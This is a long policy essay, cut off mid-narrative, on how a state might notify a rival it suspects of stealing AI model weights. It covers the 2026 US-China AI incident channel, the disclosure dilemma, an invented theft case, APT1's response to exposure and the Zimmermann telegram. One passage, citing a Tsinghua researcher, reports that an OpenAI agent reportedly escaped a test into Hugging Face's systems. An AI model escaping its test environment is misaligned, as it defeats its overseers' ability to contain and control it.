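# Notifying a rival state suspected of causing an AI incident

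## What is the problem, and which channel would carry the warning?

An incident notification is a message from one government to another that a dangerous event has happened or is under way. States send these messages about nuclear accidents, missile launches and disease outbreaks, mostly because the danger can cross a border and the neighbour can respond. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI). Such a warning is much harder to send when the government that should receive it also seems to have caused the incident.

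Theft is the clearest example of the difficulty. An AI model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies them and has enough computers can run the model where its developer can't monitor it or switch it off. Suppose an American company discovers that someone has copied the weights of its strongest model to servers in China. The model is so good at finding software flaws that only a few customers had access to it. American intelligence also has an intercepted conversation suggesting that a Chinese state agency ordered the theft.

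Beijing is now best placed to limit the damage. Its police can seize the servers, and its regulators can order a hosting company to take the copy offline before criminals get hold of it. Washington can do neither. If the thieves were a gang, or a contractor hoping to sell the weights, Chinese officials have good reason of their own to want the copy found. But if the state agency ordered the theft, it would learn from a warning that the Americans had noticed, and perhaps how. It could then move the copy somewhere safer and start looking for the conversation that revealed the theft.

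That last step puts at risk what intelligence officials call "sources and methods", the people, intercepts, sensors and techniques that produce intelligence. The judgment that a state agency was behind the theft is an attribution, which means working out, and sometimes saying publicly, who carried out an attack and who ordered it. Attribution can take weeks and may never become certain, while containment has to start within hours or days to do much good. The same problem arises when an AI system attacks a government's networks, but in that case the suspected state may be the only one able to stop the system and may itself have lost control of it.

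Governments have no agreed definition of an "AI incident". In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, use a fairly strict one. They count only discrete events in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly or falls into the wrong hands, and the danger to life or property calls for an urgent, large-scale response. This excludes slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance. Theft fits the definition a little awkwardly, because copied weights hurt nobody until someone uses them. Elmgren and Koh still include some thefts, which seems right, since it is too late for containment once the harm arrives.

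### The channel agreed in September 2026

Before 2026, the United States and China had held one official round of talks on AI, in May 2024. It helped produce an agreement later that year that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons, but the talks then lapsed for two years. When Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to resume them. The first American description of the talks' purpose covered only threats from outside the two governments. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported that the two sides would write a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" away from the strongest systems.

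After talks in New York on 20 September with China's Vice Premier He Lifeng, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*). That category is wider than misuse by criminals or terrorists, and on its face it could include theft by a state. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, added that Bessent presented the mechanism as a means of communication, not a treaty, and that the US kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks. Those controls are the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. The day after the proposal, China had not said whether it would accept.

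It accepted within the week. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) is the American record of the summit that followed in Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant lines from it and from China's State Council. The American text commits the two countries to "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The Chinese text has the same phrase with "AI" in place of "SI". Both governments also announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November" in the American version and "in November" in the Chinese one.

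Each government devoted a single sentence to the channel, and neither defined an incident. They also used different names for the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence". The State Council kept the ordinary term. A week after the summit, Brown's Axios article *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026) still described the system as something Washington was going to propose. Most likely, the leaders had agreed to have a channel and left its contents for later.

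Bessent gave the fullest public account of the dialogue's purpose on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command, and he mentioned the direct channel for alerts. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, covered the same speech in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), which reported the dialogue and its purpose but omitted the alert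 channel.

The word "its" in two accounts of this speech matters to a government that suspects theft. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) paraphrased Bessent as describing a channel through which either nation can alert the other to serious incidents "involving its models". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) gave the same limit. Reuters did not, and neither government's September statement contains it. "Its" most naturally refers to the sender's own models. A channel with that limit would be well suited to a government that wants to warn, without accusing anybody, that one of its own systems has got loose, may reach the other country's networks and should not be taken for an attack.

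Read literally, a rule limited to the sender's own models would still cover theft by the recipient, because a stolen American model is still an American model, even if someone uses the stolen copy to attack American hospitals. The rule would exclude an attack on American networks by a Chinese model, or by a model that nobody has yet identified. In those cases the victim would badly want to ask what is going on, but would have to wait for the other side to admit responsibility.

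The purpose Bessent described is a bigger obstacle than the pronoun. A state that steals a rival's model is not acting on a misunderstanding, and the risk it creates is only partly shared. A notice of theft addressed to the suspected thief would therefore fit poorly in a channel built for accidents, even if nothing in the wording forbids it. Much could still change, since these are paraphrases of a speech and not the terms of an agreement.

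EconoTimes noted on 17 November that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. Nothing published obliges either side to send an alert or reply to one. Christopher LaRoche, whose article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* EconoTimes summarised, pointed to the Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow, which later added a line for cyber incidents, as an example of such communication. He argued that the United States and China still lack shared criteria for when an incident deserves notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. That is sensible advice for building trust,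 but a government reporting a theft may be unable to give useful details without revealing sensitive ones.

Bessent had said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November would advance the dialogue. The meeting lasted an hour. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists better communication on AI risks among the results of the earlier summits. The leaders' opening remarks that she quotes are about the general state of relations, Iran, shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and farm trade. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told her that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls and that both sides might prefer something easy. If he is right, officials below the leaders will work out the terms of the channel, probably slowly.

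### A proposal that leaves hostile states out

Elmgren and Koh wrote their proposal between the May summit and the September agreement, and it remains much more specific than anything the governments have published. They want a voluntary bilateral channel, with no enforceable commitments, for sharing factual, technical information about urgent incidents. Officials would use it routinely between emergencies, so that the people at each end already know each other and the procedure when one occurs.

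Under the proposal, civilian agencies would run the channel. The State Department could lead for the United States, since it already hosts the US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges notices about nuclear weapons with Moscow. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main point of contact with the leading AI companies, would provide technical help. For China, the Foreign Ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's lead AI regulator, or the regulator could lead alone if speed and expertise matter most.

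Whether an incident falls within the proposed channel's scope depends partly on who caused it. Elmgren and Koh would use the channel for misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions, loss of control, unintended effects across borders, and "third-party theft", meaning theft by someone other than the two governments. But they write, "Clearly adversarial, state-attributed incidents should be handled through other mechanisms." The channel is also "not a venue for attribution, intelligence exchange, or broader AI-governance disputes". In the case of the stolen weights, the channel would cover theft by a gang but not by the state agency.

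Elmgren and Koh do not argue for this line at length, but the rest of the design explains it. A voluntary channel lasts only as long as both governments want it. Elmgren and Koh worry that China might demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements, and they think the best protection is for both sides to see roughly equal danger and equal benefit. An accusation of state theft immediately upsets that balance by making one government the complainant and the other the defendant. The next routine exchange would be awkward, if it happened at all. The line also means the sender does not have to show evidence of who was responsible.

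All of this makes sense when the sender already knows what kind of actor is responsible, as in Elmgren and Koh's example, where non-state thieves hold "frontier model weights" that are spreading across the world's networks. In the first hours of a real theft, the company knows that a very large file left its network through an account that should not have had access. It does not know whether an insider, a criminal or an intelligence officer was using the account, and some hackers work both for a state and for themselves. The sender would need to know who was responsible to choose the right channel, and that takes longest to find out.

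The wording does leave a way round this. An incident is not "state-attributed" until somebody attributes it, so a government could report the bare facts of the theft, leave out any view about the thief, and move the matter elsewhere if the evidence later pointed to the recipient. Cases with an unknown culprit would then start inside the channel. This is probably the most workable version of the proposal, and it keeps the hope of early containment. But it also means telling a possible thief about the discovery in the hours when the news is most useful to them. And by moving the matter later, the sender would reveal that it had changed its mind about who did it.

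Elmgren and Koh would leave hostile cases to "other mechanisms", which they do not name. The existing ones they describe are the Beijing-Washington hotline, a military line called the Defense Telephone Link, and contacts through embassies and other parts of government. They argue for a new channel because these lack speed, technical expertise, agreed procedures and the ability to survive a political quarrel. A call on the military line, for instance, requires 48 hours' notice. The proposal thus sends the most dangerous incidents back to channels that they consider unfit for AI. It can still make sense to limit the new channel to accidents, since a channel that handles accidents well is worth having and one that tried to handle everything might handle nothing. But the limit does little to solve the problem of how to notify a suspected culprit.

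A second IAPS proposal narrows the gap somewhat. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends a standing dialogue to agree definitions of risks and incidents, share information routinely, set procedures for notification, and consult after an incident to review what happened. Its model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces meet regularly to discuss safety at sea. If both governments know that a review will follow, the first message can stay factual and leave the question of blame for the review. But China might not take part in a review of a theft it denied. Godek and Elmgren conclude from past dialogues that they last when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some value in taking part, and a government accused of theft would see little value in it.

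### What Chinese experts want from the dialogue

Chinese specialists have mostly welcomed the talks, for reasons close to Bessent's. Xiao Qian, the deputy head of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, set them out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), three weeks before the September summit. Her main fear is that a malfunction, such as a false warning or an unintended action in cyberspace, could look like a deliberate attack, and that a government with little time or trust might retaliate before it learned the truth. She cites a case from 2026 in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped from a test into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, and an open Chinese model helped to contain it. OpenAI is also American, and if either company had been Chinese, the first reports would have been easy to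 misread.

Xiao proposes a modest remedy that would begin with designated emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which could grow into something more formal. They would cover a broad range of matters, including newly found vulnerabilities and significant cyber events that involve AI. She also sees a practical obstacle that the official statements don't mention. Most of the knowledge about frontier AI is in companies and universities, while governments have the authority to manage a crisis, so the person who answers the telephone may not understand the message.

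Other Chinese views appear in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from the time of the May summit. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning if the exchange is mutual. She writes that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, wants to build on the 2024 understanding about nuclear weapons and to assess cross-border dangers, such as AI agents that escape control or terrorists who misuse them. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a long-established foreign policy think tank, stresses loss of control and argues that only China and the United States have the capacity to lead a global response. None of these writers speaks for the government, and Xiao complains that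 Beijing has not yet set out a clear public agenda.

They discuss accidents and misuse by third parties as shared risks, but not the theft of one government's AI by the other. Xiao treats the taking of American technology as a source of mistrust. After American accusations that Chinese firms had distilled leading US models (trained their own on the outputs), Bessent floated sanctions against Chinese AI companies, and China's Commerce Ministry responded by accusing the US of double standards and "AI hegemonism". Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a round of talks. Given that history, a Chinese official might well read even a neutrally worded notice of stolen weights as the start of a sanctions case. Cai's condition also matters here, because a channel in which Washington reports thefts and Beijing receives the reports would not look mutual to Beijing.

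### How earlier lines did in a crisis

The United States and China have had direct lines for decades, but communication over them has tended to stop when relations were at their worst. Elmgren and Koh give four examples. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, and calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered. The same happened in 2001 after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island. China left the Defense Telephone Link dormant in 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and again in 2023, when a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. China never formally suspended the link, but in 2022 it cancelled several related military talks in protest, which Elmgren and Koh judge made the link unusable in practice.

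In 1999 China was the injured party and the United States had strong reason to explain itself, while in 2023 the United States had the complaint. The line failed both times, so the silence does not seem to depend on which side is accused. Refusing a call lets a government show anger and gain time to decide on its story, and a government suspected of theft would have both motives.

Elmgren and Koh give only four cases, chosen to illustrate a fault, and do not count the calls that got through. We can't tell from these cases how often the lines fail, only that they have failed in several well-known crises. The cases also only partly support their preference for civilian hosts. The military link failed in 2022 and 2023, as they would predict, but the Beijing-Washington hotline, which connects the two political leaderships, also failed in 1999 and 2001.

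Both governments seem to know that the military lines need work. At the September summit they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, alongside the AI channel, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the emphasis on working-level contact as an effort to make the current stability outlast the two presidents' personal diplomacy. Regular contact would help with the 48-hour delay and the missing expertise. It would help less if a government had decided not to answer. An American official with evidence of Chinese theft would have to plan for that possibility, and for what China might learn if it did answer.

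## What does a warning reveal to the state that did it?

A state that learns, usually by spying, that another has broken an international rule would gain by proving the violation, but the proof would also reveal how it found out. *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, calls this a "disclosure dilemma". Carnegie and Carson developed their theory for matters such as nuclear weapons, war crimes and trade, but most of it also applies to a warning about stolen AI model weights.

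Carnegie and Carson's theory concerns "sensitive information", meaning private information that, if widely known, others could use to change their behaviour in ways that harm the discloser. Revealing it can bring an "incrimination benefit", the political gain from showing that a state broke a rule, and an "adaptation cost", the harm done when others change their behaviour because of what they have learned. A government faces a dilemma only when both are present. One with evidence against its own ally gains little by publishing it and keeps quiet, while one whose evidence reveals nothing that others could use against it can simply publish. Carnegie and Carson argue that a government facing the dilemma usually stays silent.

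A state can adapt to what a disclosure reveals, which can damage the current case or future ones. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves, and Serbian leaders had the graves destroyed and the evidence scattered. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy published aerial photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. In a memorandum the following March, quoted by Carnegie and Carson, the CIA predicted that "the Soviets will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". A government that reports the theft of model weights to the state that stole them risks both kinds of damage.

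A state can reveal less by removing the sensitive details and sending only its conclusion, which intelligence officials call "scrubbing". Carnegie and Carson see two problems with this. The recipient often can't act on a bare conclusion, and it has good reason to doubt one from a government with a stake in the outcome. In a 2019 article for Good Authority, a political science site, they give an example from that year. The US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia had conducted nuclear tests with an explosive yield, but it released no evidence, and Russia's Foreign Ministry dismissed the claim as a "crude provocation". Releasing evidence doesn't always convince others either. When the US military released a video that appeared to show an Iranian crew removing an unexploded mine from an oil tanker, even some American allies questioned it.

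A government that carried out the theft already knows it happened, so it will believe even the barest warning. Officials who don't know about the theft, either because their state is innocent or because the agency responsible hasn't told them, need more detail. The sender therefore adds detail to persuade these officials, but the people behind the theft learn the most from it.

### Why a confidential body does not solve it

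Carnegie and Carson's remedy is for a state to give its evidence to a few vetted officials at an international organisation, who check it against other sources and then publish their conclusions without the sensitive parts. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted rules of this kind. The United States, which had been reluctant to share intelligence with the tribunal, then handed over material that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president.

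Their main test of the idea concerns the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world. Until the early 1990s it mostly verified member states' declarations about their own activities. It began to accept intelligence from members about one another after a secret weapons programme was discovered in Iraq, according to *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of the book. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) presents new data on intelligence disclosures to the agency and analyses every case of nuclear proliferation. Its replication data include files from the IAEA, the CIA's public reading room and several archives. Once the agency could protect intelligence better, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

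The result on sharing is fairly convincing, since it follows directly from the theory. The fall in suspected facilities is harder to interpret. The reform came just as the Cold War ended, which changed much else in nuclear politics, and Carnegie and Carson discuss this as a rival explanation. A facility also becomes "suspected" only when somebody notices it, so better hiding could explain part of the fall. States also chose what intelligence to share. The United States supplied the most, and the agency looked harder at Iran than at Pakistan, an American ally.

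Even if the remedy worked perfectly for nuclear inspections, it would do little for a government that wants its rival to seize a stolen model. The remedy keeps evidence from the violator, but here the violator controls the servers. A trusted body could examine the American intercept and tell other governments that the accusation was sound, which would help build support for sanctions. But someone would still have to ask Beijing to take the copy offline and tell it roughly where the copy was. Beijing would learn the same thing from that request no matter who made it.

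Carnegie and Carson deliberately leave private diplomacy between two states out of their theory. An official at one organisation told them that its members expect a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems. Carnegie and Carson reasonably reply that the information is still hidden from nearly everyone else. This weakness matters more here than in their own cases, because a state able to steal weights from a leading AI company is probably one of those few.

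Vetting by a neutral body does not oblige the accused state to concede anything either. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) noted Iran's claim, made since 2008, that the allegations of nuclear weapons work rested on falsified intelligence, and Iran could point to the false American claims about Iraq. The neutral body also takes a risk. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues that sharing intelligence is critical to verifying arms control agreements but creates dangers for both verifiers and intelligence agencies.

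### An invented case

This example helps show what a thief could learn from each version of a warning. States A and B are rivals. Over six nights, from 3 to 8 March, B's intelligence service copies the weights of a frontier model from a laboratory in A. The laboratory's logs record only the last four nights of transfers, and an engineer notices them on 17 March. On 20 March a security firm reports that the receiving servers match infrastructure used in earlier break-ins that it attributes to B. On 22 March A's own intelligence service produces an intercept in which two officers in B discuss the files and mention their unit. A does not know that B has also broken into a second laboratory.

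The logs record what left the laboratory and when. The server match points to B, although another group could have used or imitated the same servers. The intercept is the best evidence of who ordered the theft, but B could stop the interception within a day if it knew which conversation A had heard.

On 23 March A decides to write to B, and its officials consider four drafts:

- **General:** someone has copied the weights of an advanced AI model from a laboratory in A, the copy may be on servers in B, and A would like help in finding it.
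- **Dated:** the same, with the four nights that appear in the logs.
- **Technical:** the same, with the addresses of the receiving servers and digital fingerprints of the intruders' tools. Security firms call such details "indicators".
- **Naming the unit:** the same, with a statement that a particular unit of B's intelligence service carried out the theft.

Each addition to the message makes it more useful to B if B is innocent, but a guilty B also learns more about A from it.

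A guilty B learns from the general warning that A has noticed a theft, that A took at most 15 days after the last transfer to notice it, and that A has some reason to look for the copy in B. B can't immediately tell which of the two laboratories raised the alarm, so it remains uncertain about how much A knows. That uncertainty helps A, but it doesn't protect the copy, because B already knows enough to decide to move the files. A could reveal a little less by sending the same notice to many governments and leaving out the location, but the police in an innocent B would then have less reason to search.

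The dated version lets B compare A's list of nights with its own. B copied files on six nights, but A mentions only four. The most likely explanation is that A's records missed the first two, though A may have left them out on purpose. The exact dates also suggest that A is working from records of network traffic, because an informant in B would be more likely to know that the files had arrived than when each part had left. If A adds that the laboratory raised the alarm on 17 March, B learns that the discovery came nine days after the last transfer.

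The technical version contains the server addresses, which an honest police force needs most because they identify the machines to seize. If B is guilty, the same list shows it what A has found. B could infer that A may not have connected it to the servers missing from the list. B would probably also stop using the listed servers entirely, because they now put its other operations at risk. The security firm would then lose a way of following those operations, including some against victims who have nothing to do with AI.

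The version that names the unit raises a more dangerous question for A. Server logs rarely show which office gave an order, so B's security officers will wonder whether A has an informant or is listening to someone's conversations. How strongly they suspect this depends on whether A could have found the name in another way. Suppose they begin by putting the chance that A is listening to the unit at 10 per cent. They think A would name the unit half the time if it were listening, and one time in twenty if it were not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

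(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.53.

Their suspicion has risen from 10 to 53 per cent. If they thought A would send the general warning 80 per cent of the time when listening and 60 per cent when not, the same formula would give only 13 per cent after that warning. The figures are made up, but they show that a detail exposes a source more when A would be less likely to know it without that source. If the unit had left so many public traces that outsiders could name it 30 per cent of the time, naming it would raise the suspicion only to about 16 per cent.

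### Timing and silence

B can learn from the date of the message as well as from its contents. A writes on 23 March, one day after receiving the intercept. If the officers spoke only shortly before that, B's investigators may well ask who said what that week. A could wait until the connection was less obvious, but B would have the copy to itself in the meantime.

B will also notice that none of the drafts mentions the second laboratory. It will probably conclude that A hasn't discovered the break-in there, and it may continue with more confidence. But A could know about the second intrusion and be watching it quietly. If A usually keeps such discoveries to itself, B can infer little from its silence. If A has promised to report every serious theft within a few days, B can be fairly sure after a week without a message that A hasn't noticed the break-in.

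Reliable reporting makes a notification channel more useful for accidents, but it also lets a thief infer from silence that the theft has probably not been detected. The voluntary channel that Elmgren and Koh propose mostly avoids this problem. A binding rule to notify within a fixed time would make it worse, unless the rule exempted cases in which the sender suspected the recipient. With that exemption, however, a recipient could infer from any notice that it was probably not under suspicion.

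### What exposed intruders changed

B's likely reaction matters as much as its inferences, and the case of the Chinese hacking group APT1 provides some evidence. In 2010 the American security firm Mandiant wrote that it could not determine how far the Chinese government was involved in break-ins like APT1's. In February 2013 it published a long report saying that APT1 was Unit 61398 of the Chinese army (Mandiant, 2013). *Cyber Defense in a Post APT 1 World*, a presentation by a Mandiant employee (Essner, 2014), lists the evidence, which included technical data from more than 140 intrusions, registration records for the group's infrastructure, and Chinese military and government documents. Mandiant could name the unit without giving away an intercept because it could show another way to identify it.

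Mandiant also released more than 3,000 indicators, and APT1 reacted within a day. According to Essner's timeline, the group worked normally on Monday 18 February, the report appeared at ten that night, and on Tuesday the group carried out what looked like a prepared plan. It abandoned exposed internet domains, removed tools from victims' machines and installed new ones. Three months later, Mandiant found that APT1 had stopped using the vast majority of the infrastructure in the report, according to *Adversary Brains* (2026).

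But APT1 replaced only the parts of its infrastructure that Mandiant had exposed, according to The Diplomat's *China Expands Cyber Spying* (2014), which summarises the firm's next annual report. Essner likewise reports that the indicators Mandiant had held back did not change. This is encouraging for a government that wants to send a partial warning. In this case at least, the intruders did not assume that their opponent knew more than it had published, and the unpublished knowledge remained useful.

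The interruption to their work was temporary. According to The Diplomat, APT1 and a second exposed group, APT12, waited one to two months before resuming any operations and about six months before returning to their earlier pace. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mandiant* dates the return to normal to about 22 July 2013, five months after the report. By the middle of that summer, APT12's activity was well above its average for 2011 and 2012. *Comment Crew, China-based group of hackers is changing tactics* (Paganini, 2013) quotes a FireEye researcher who described the pause as "a little breather" for APT1, which is also known as Comment Crew.

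Mandiant had expected APT1 to change its methods and become harder to track. But two months after Mandiant's report, the security company Cyber Squared found no significant change in the group's malware, its targets or how it controlled infected machines, according to Help Net Security's *APT1 cyber espionage group is back to their old tricks*. Cyber Squared's working theory was that APT1 didn't need to change because its old methods still worked. This is consistent with Mandiant's findings, because servers and domains are easier to replace than working habits, so a group under pressure will replace only what was exposed and easy to change. *Adversary Brains* treats APT1 as a clear example of how indicators go stale within months while distinctive behaviour lasts.

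Other intruders have changed more. *Adversary Brains* also cites a warning from the US cyber defence agency about hackers who often alter their techniques, and Essner mentions a case in which attackers replaced all their tools and infrastructure within two days. Criminals are no easier to predict. *Marked for Disruption* (2021), a study of malware operations that authorities had targeted for takedown, found previously undocumented reactions. One operation suddenly and sharply increased its downloads near the end of the observation period. The study concludes that anyone planning a takedown must expect some reaction but may find it very hard to predict, especially if they see only part of the operation.

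The published record also probably overrepresents intruders who kept their habits. Mandiant recognised APT1 after the report by what had stayed the same. If a group replaced everything, the firm might well count it as a new group or miss it altogether.

Mandiant's accounts differ on whether exposure affects a state's other operations. In its follow-up three months after the report, the firm said it knew of more than 20 other such groups in China and had seen "no significant changes in their operations", as SecurityWeek reported. Essner wrote a year later that all the suspected Chinese groups had reacted in a coordinated way. Perhaps the groups all paused briefly and then resumed unchanged, which would make both statements roughly true. A warning about one theft would harm A far more if every unit in B changed its behaviour in response.

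All this evidence is less comforting for a stolen model than for an espionage campaign. APT1 needed continued access to its victims, so a pause of several months gave them some relief. B already has the weights and loses nothing by abandoning the servers it used. It needs only a few hours to move or duplicate the copy, so APT1's reaction on the first Tuesday is more relevant to containment than its return to work in July.

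Unlike a private warning, Mandiant's publication let any organisation search its own network for the 3,000 indicators, so others gained some protection even though the firm lost visibility. If A sends its indicators only to B, B can adapt and nobody else is safer. A could help protect its laboratories and allies by giving them the same indicators first, if it could do so without a long delay.

### When disclosure costs little

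Some evidence can go into a warning with almost no harm to the sender. Carnegie and Carson point out that disclosure does no harm if the other side can't adapt, as when a country learns that a satellite is watching its nuclear site but can't afford to move the site underground. Stolen weights are easy to move, but the large computing centre needed to run a frontier model for many users is not. If A had spotted the copy running in such a centre from the outside, B might not be able to do much to adapt.

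Disclosure also reveals little when B already knows about the method or will soon learn of it. Any competent intruder assumes that an AI laboratory keeps logs, so A gives away little by admitting that it has some, although exact dates would still show where the gaps are. If the laboratory is about to tell its customers about the theft, or a newspaper has the story, B will learn that A noticed, whatever A's government decides. Old information is also safer to disclose. A list of servers that the intruders abandoned last year shows them their past mistakes, but A has no ongoing monitoring of those servers to lose.

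Finally, the sender wants some kinds of adaptation. If B responds to a warning by withdrawing from A's other laboratories, A is better off. In Carnegie and Carson's theory, only harmful changes count against disclosure. But a withdrawal helps only if B stays out, and APT1 came back within months.

In the invented case, A can mention the logs in general terms fairly safely. It can share the server addresses if the security firm has already published them or B has stopped using them. Revealing the intercept is riskier because B doesn't know about it, would not otherwise find out, and could easily silence it. The intercept is also A's best evidence that B's government ordered the theft, so A's intelligence service would want a formal comparison of gain and loss before the message even hinted at it.

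## How do intelligence services decide whether to use what they know?

Before acting on intelligence in a way that could expose its source, officials are supposed to compare what the action would achieve with the future intelligence they would lose. They call this an intelligence gain/loss assessment. The clearest published rules for it are in American military doctrine on computer networks, where this trade-off comes up often. For example, a team that disables an enemy's server may also cut off a colleague who has been secretly using it to read the enemy's email.

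JP 3-12, a US Department of Defense doctrine manual, requires an assessment "to the maximum extent practicable" before American forces act in networks their own side doesn't control. The commander responsible for the operation weighs its risks against "achieving the desired objective via other methods". The operation is therefore compared with the next best way of getting the same result, which may be much better than doing nothing. If model weights were stolen, a government could approach the hosting company directly, go through an ally's police, or help the laboratory shut the intruders out. If one of these would work nearly as well as warning the suspected state, the warning gains little and doesn't justify much risk to a source.

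Planners may not know about every capability an operation puts at risk. According to the manual, an operation may draw the adversary's attention to a system where another American agency or an ally has an undetected capability. Planners therefore have to consult the intelligence agencies, and US Cyber Command coordinates offensive operations across the government. By the manual's own account, coordinating between agencies often takes longer than coordinating within the Defense Department. After a theft of model weights, containment might no longer be possible by the time the agencies finished assessing the risk.

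These rules cover military operations, so they don't directly govern a diplomatic warning. Officials make much the same comparison when they decide whether to declassify intelligence, and the American system is clearer there about who settles disagreements. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, can order declassification after consulting the agency that collected the material, and the president can overrule them both. *Intelligence Disclosures in the Ukraine Crisis and Beyond* (Harrington, 2022) describes the ideal as a joint decision by the intelligence agencies and the White House, with the National Security Council managing the competing interests.

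### Using a secret without exposing it

An intelligence service that wants to act on what it knows without exposing its source has a few standard options. It can wait until the action is less obviously connected to the source. It can find another source for the same fact that it is willing to disclose. Or it can arrange the action so that the target will explain it in some other way. British intelligence did all three with Germany's Zimmermann telegram in 1917.

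Britain cut Germany's transatlantic cable on the first day of the First World War. *The Zimmermann Telegram*, an article in the US National Security Agency's journal *Cryptologic Quarterly*, explains that German messages to the Americas then had to travel through neutral countries or over cables that crossed enemy territory. On one route, the US ambassador in Berlin accepted coded German messages and forwarded them through Copenhagen to Washington, where the State Department delivered them to the German embassy. Room 40, the British Admiralty's codebreaking office, was reading the traffic on this route too, although the United States was neutral.

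On 16 January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent a message to his envoy in Mexico by the American route. Zimmermann wrote that Germany would begin unrestricted submarine warfare on 1 February. If that brought the United States into the war, the envoy was to offer Mexico an alliance, money and the recovery of Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. When the American ambassador asked what he was forwarding, German officials told him it concerned the Allies' reply to President Woodrow Wilson.

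Room 40 could at first read only part of the message. The early decrypt in Foreign Office Historians' *The Zimmermann telegram and Room 40* (2017) has gaps and serious mistakes. In it, Germany proposes the alliance if the Americans stay neutral, when the real condition was that they did not. Germany also expects war with Japan, which Zimmermann actually hoped to recruit. The decrypt omits the three American states.

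Even a perfect text would have been awkward to use. If Britain published it, Germany would realise that its code had been broken and replace it. If Britain showed it privately to the Americans, they would ask where it came from, and a truthful answer would reveal that Britain had been reading messages on their own diplomatic cable. They might also suspect a forgery, since Britain badly wanted them in the war.

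The solution came from how the message had reached Mexico. The German embassy there didn't have the newer code, 0075, so the embassy in Washington had re-encoded the telegram in an older one, 13040, and sent it on by commercial telegraph on 19 January. Admiral Reginald Hall, Britain's director of naval intelligence, obtained a copy of this second version from the telegraph office in Mexico City. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 001* says that his people bribed an employee. Room 40 had already worked out most of the older code, so it could fill the gaps. The copy also had a new date and heading, so anyone who studied the published text would trace the leak to the last stage of the telegram's journey. The British would probably lose the older code, but they were prepared to "sacrifice" it to protect everything else.

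Hall then waited, hoping the submarine campaign would bring the United States into the war without the telegram. But Wilson only broke off diplomatic relations, so the British gave the text to the American ambassador in London on 22 February, five weeks after Zimmermann had sent it, and told him it came from Mexico. American officials found the coded telegram in Western Union's Washington office and sent it to London, where a member of the US embassy deciphered it with a key from Room 40. Wilson could now truthfully say that his own people had obtained and deciphered it. American newspapers published the story on 1 March, Zimmermann admitted he had written the message, and the United States declared war in April.

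### What Germany concluded

The German inquiry reported on 4 April 1917, and the *Cryptologic Quarterly* article includes a translation. The investigators considered whether the Americans had broken the newer code, broken the older one, or received the text from a traitor.

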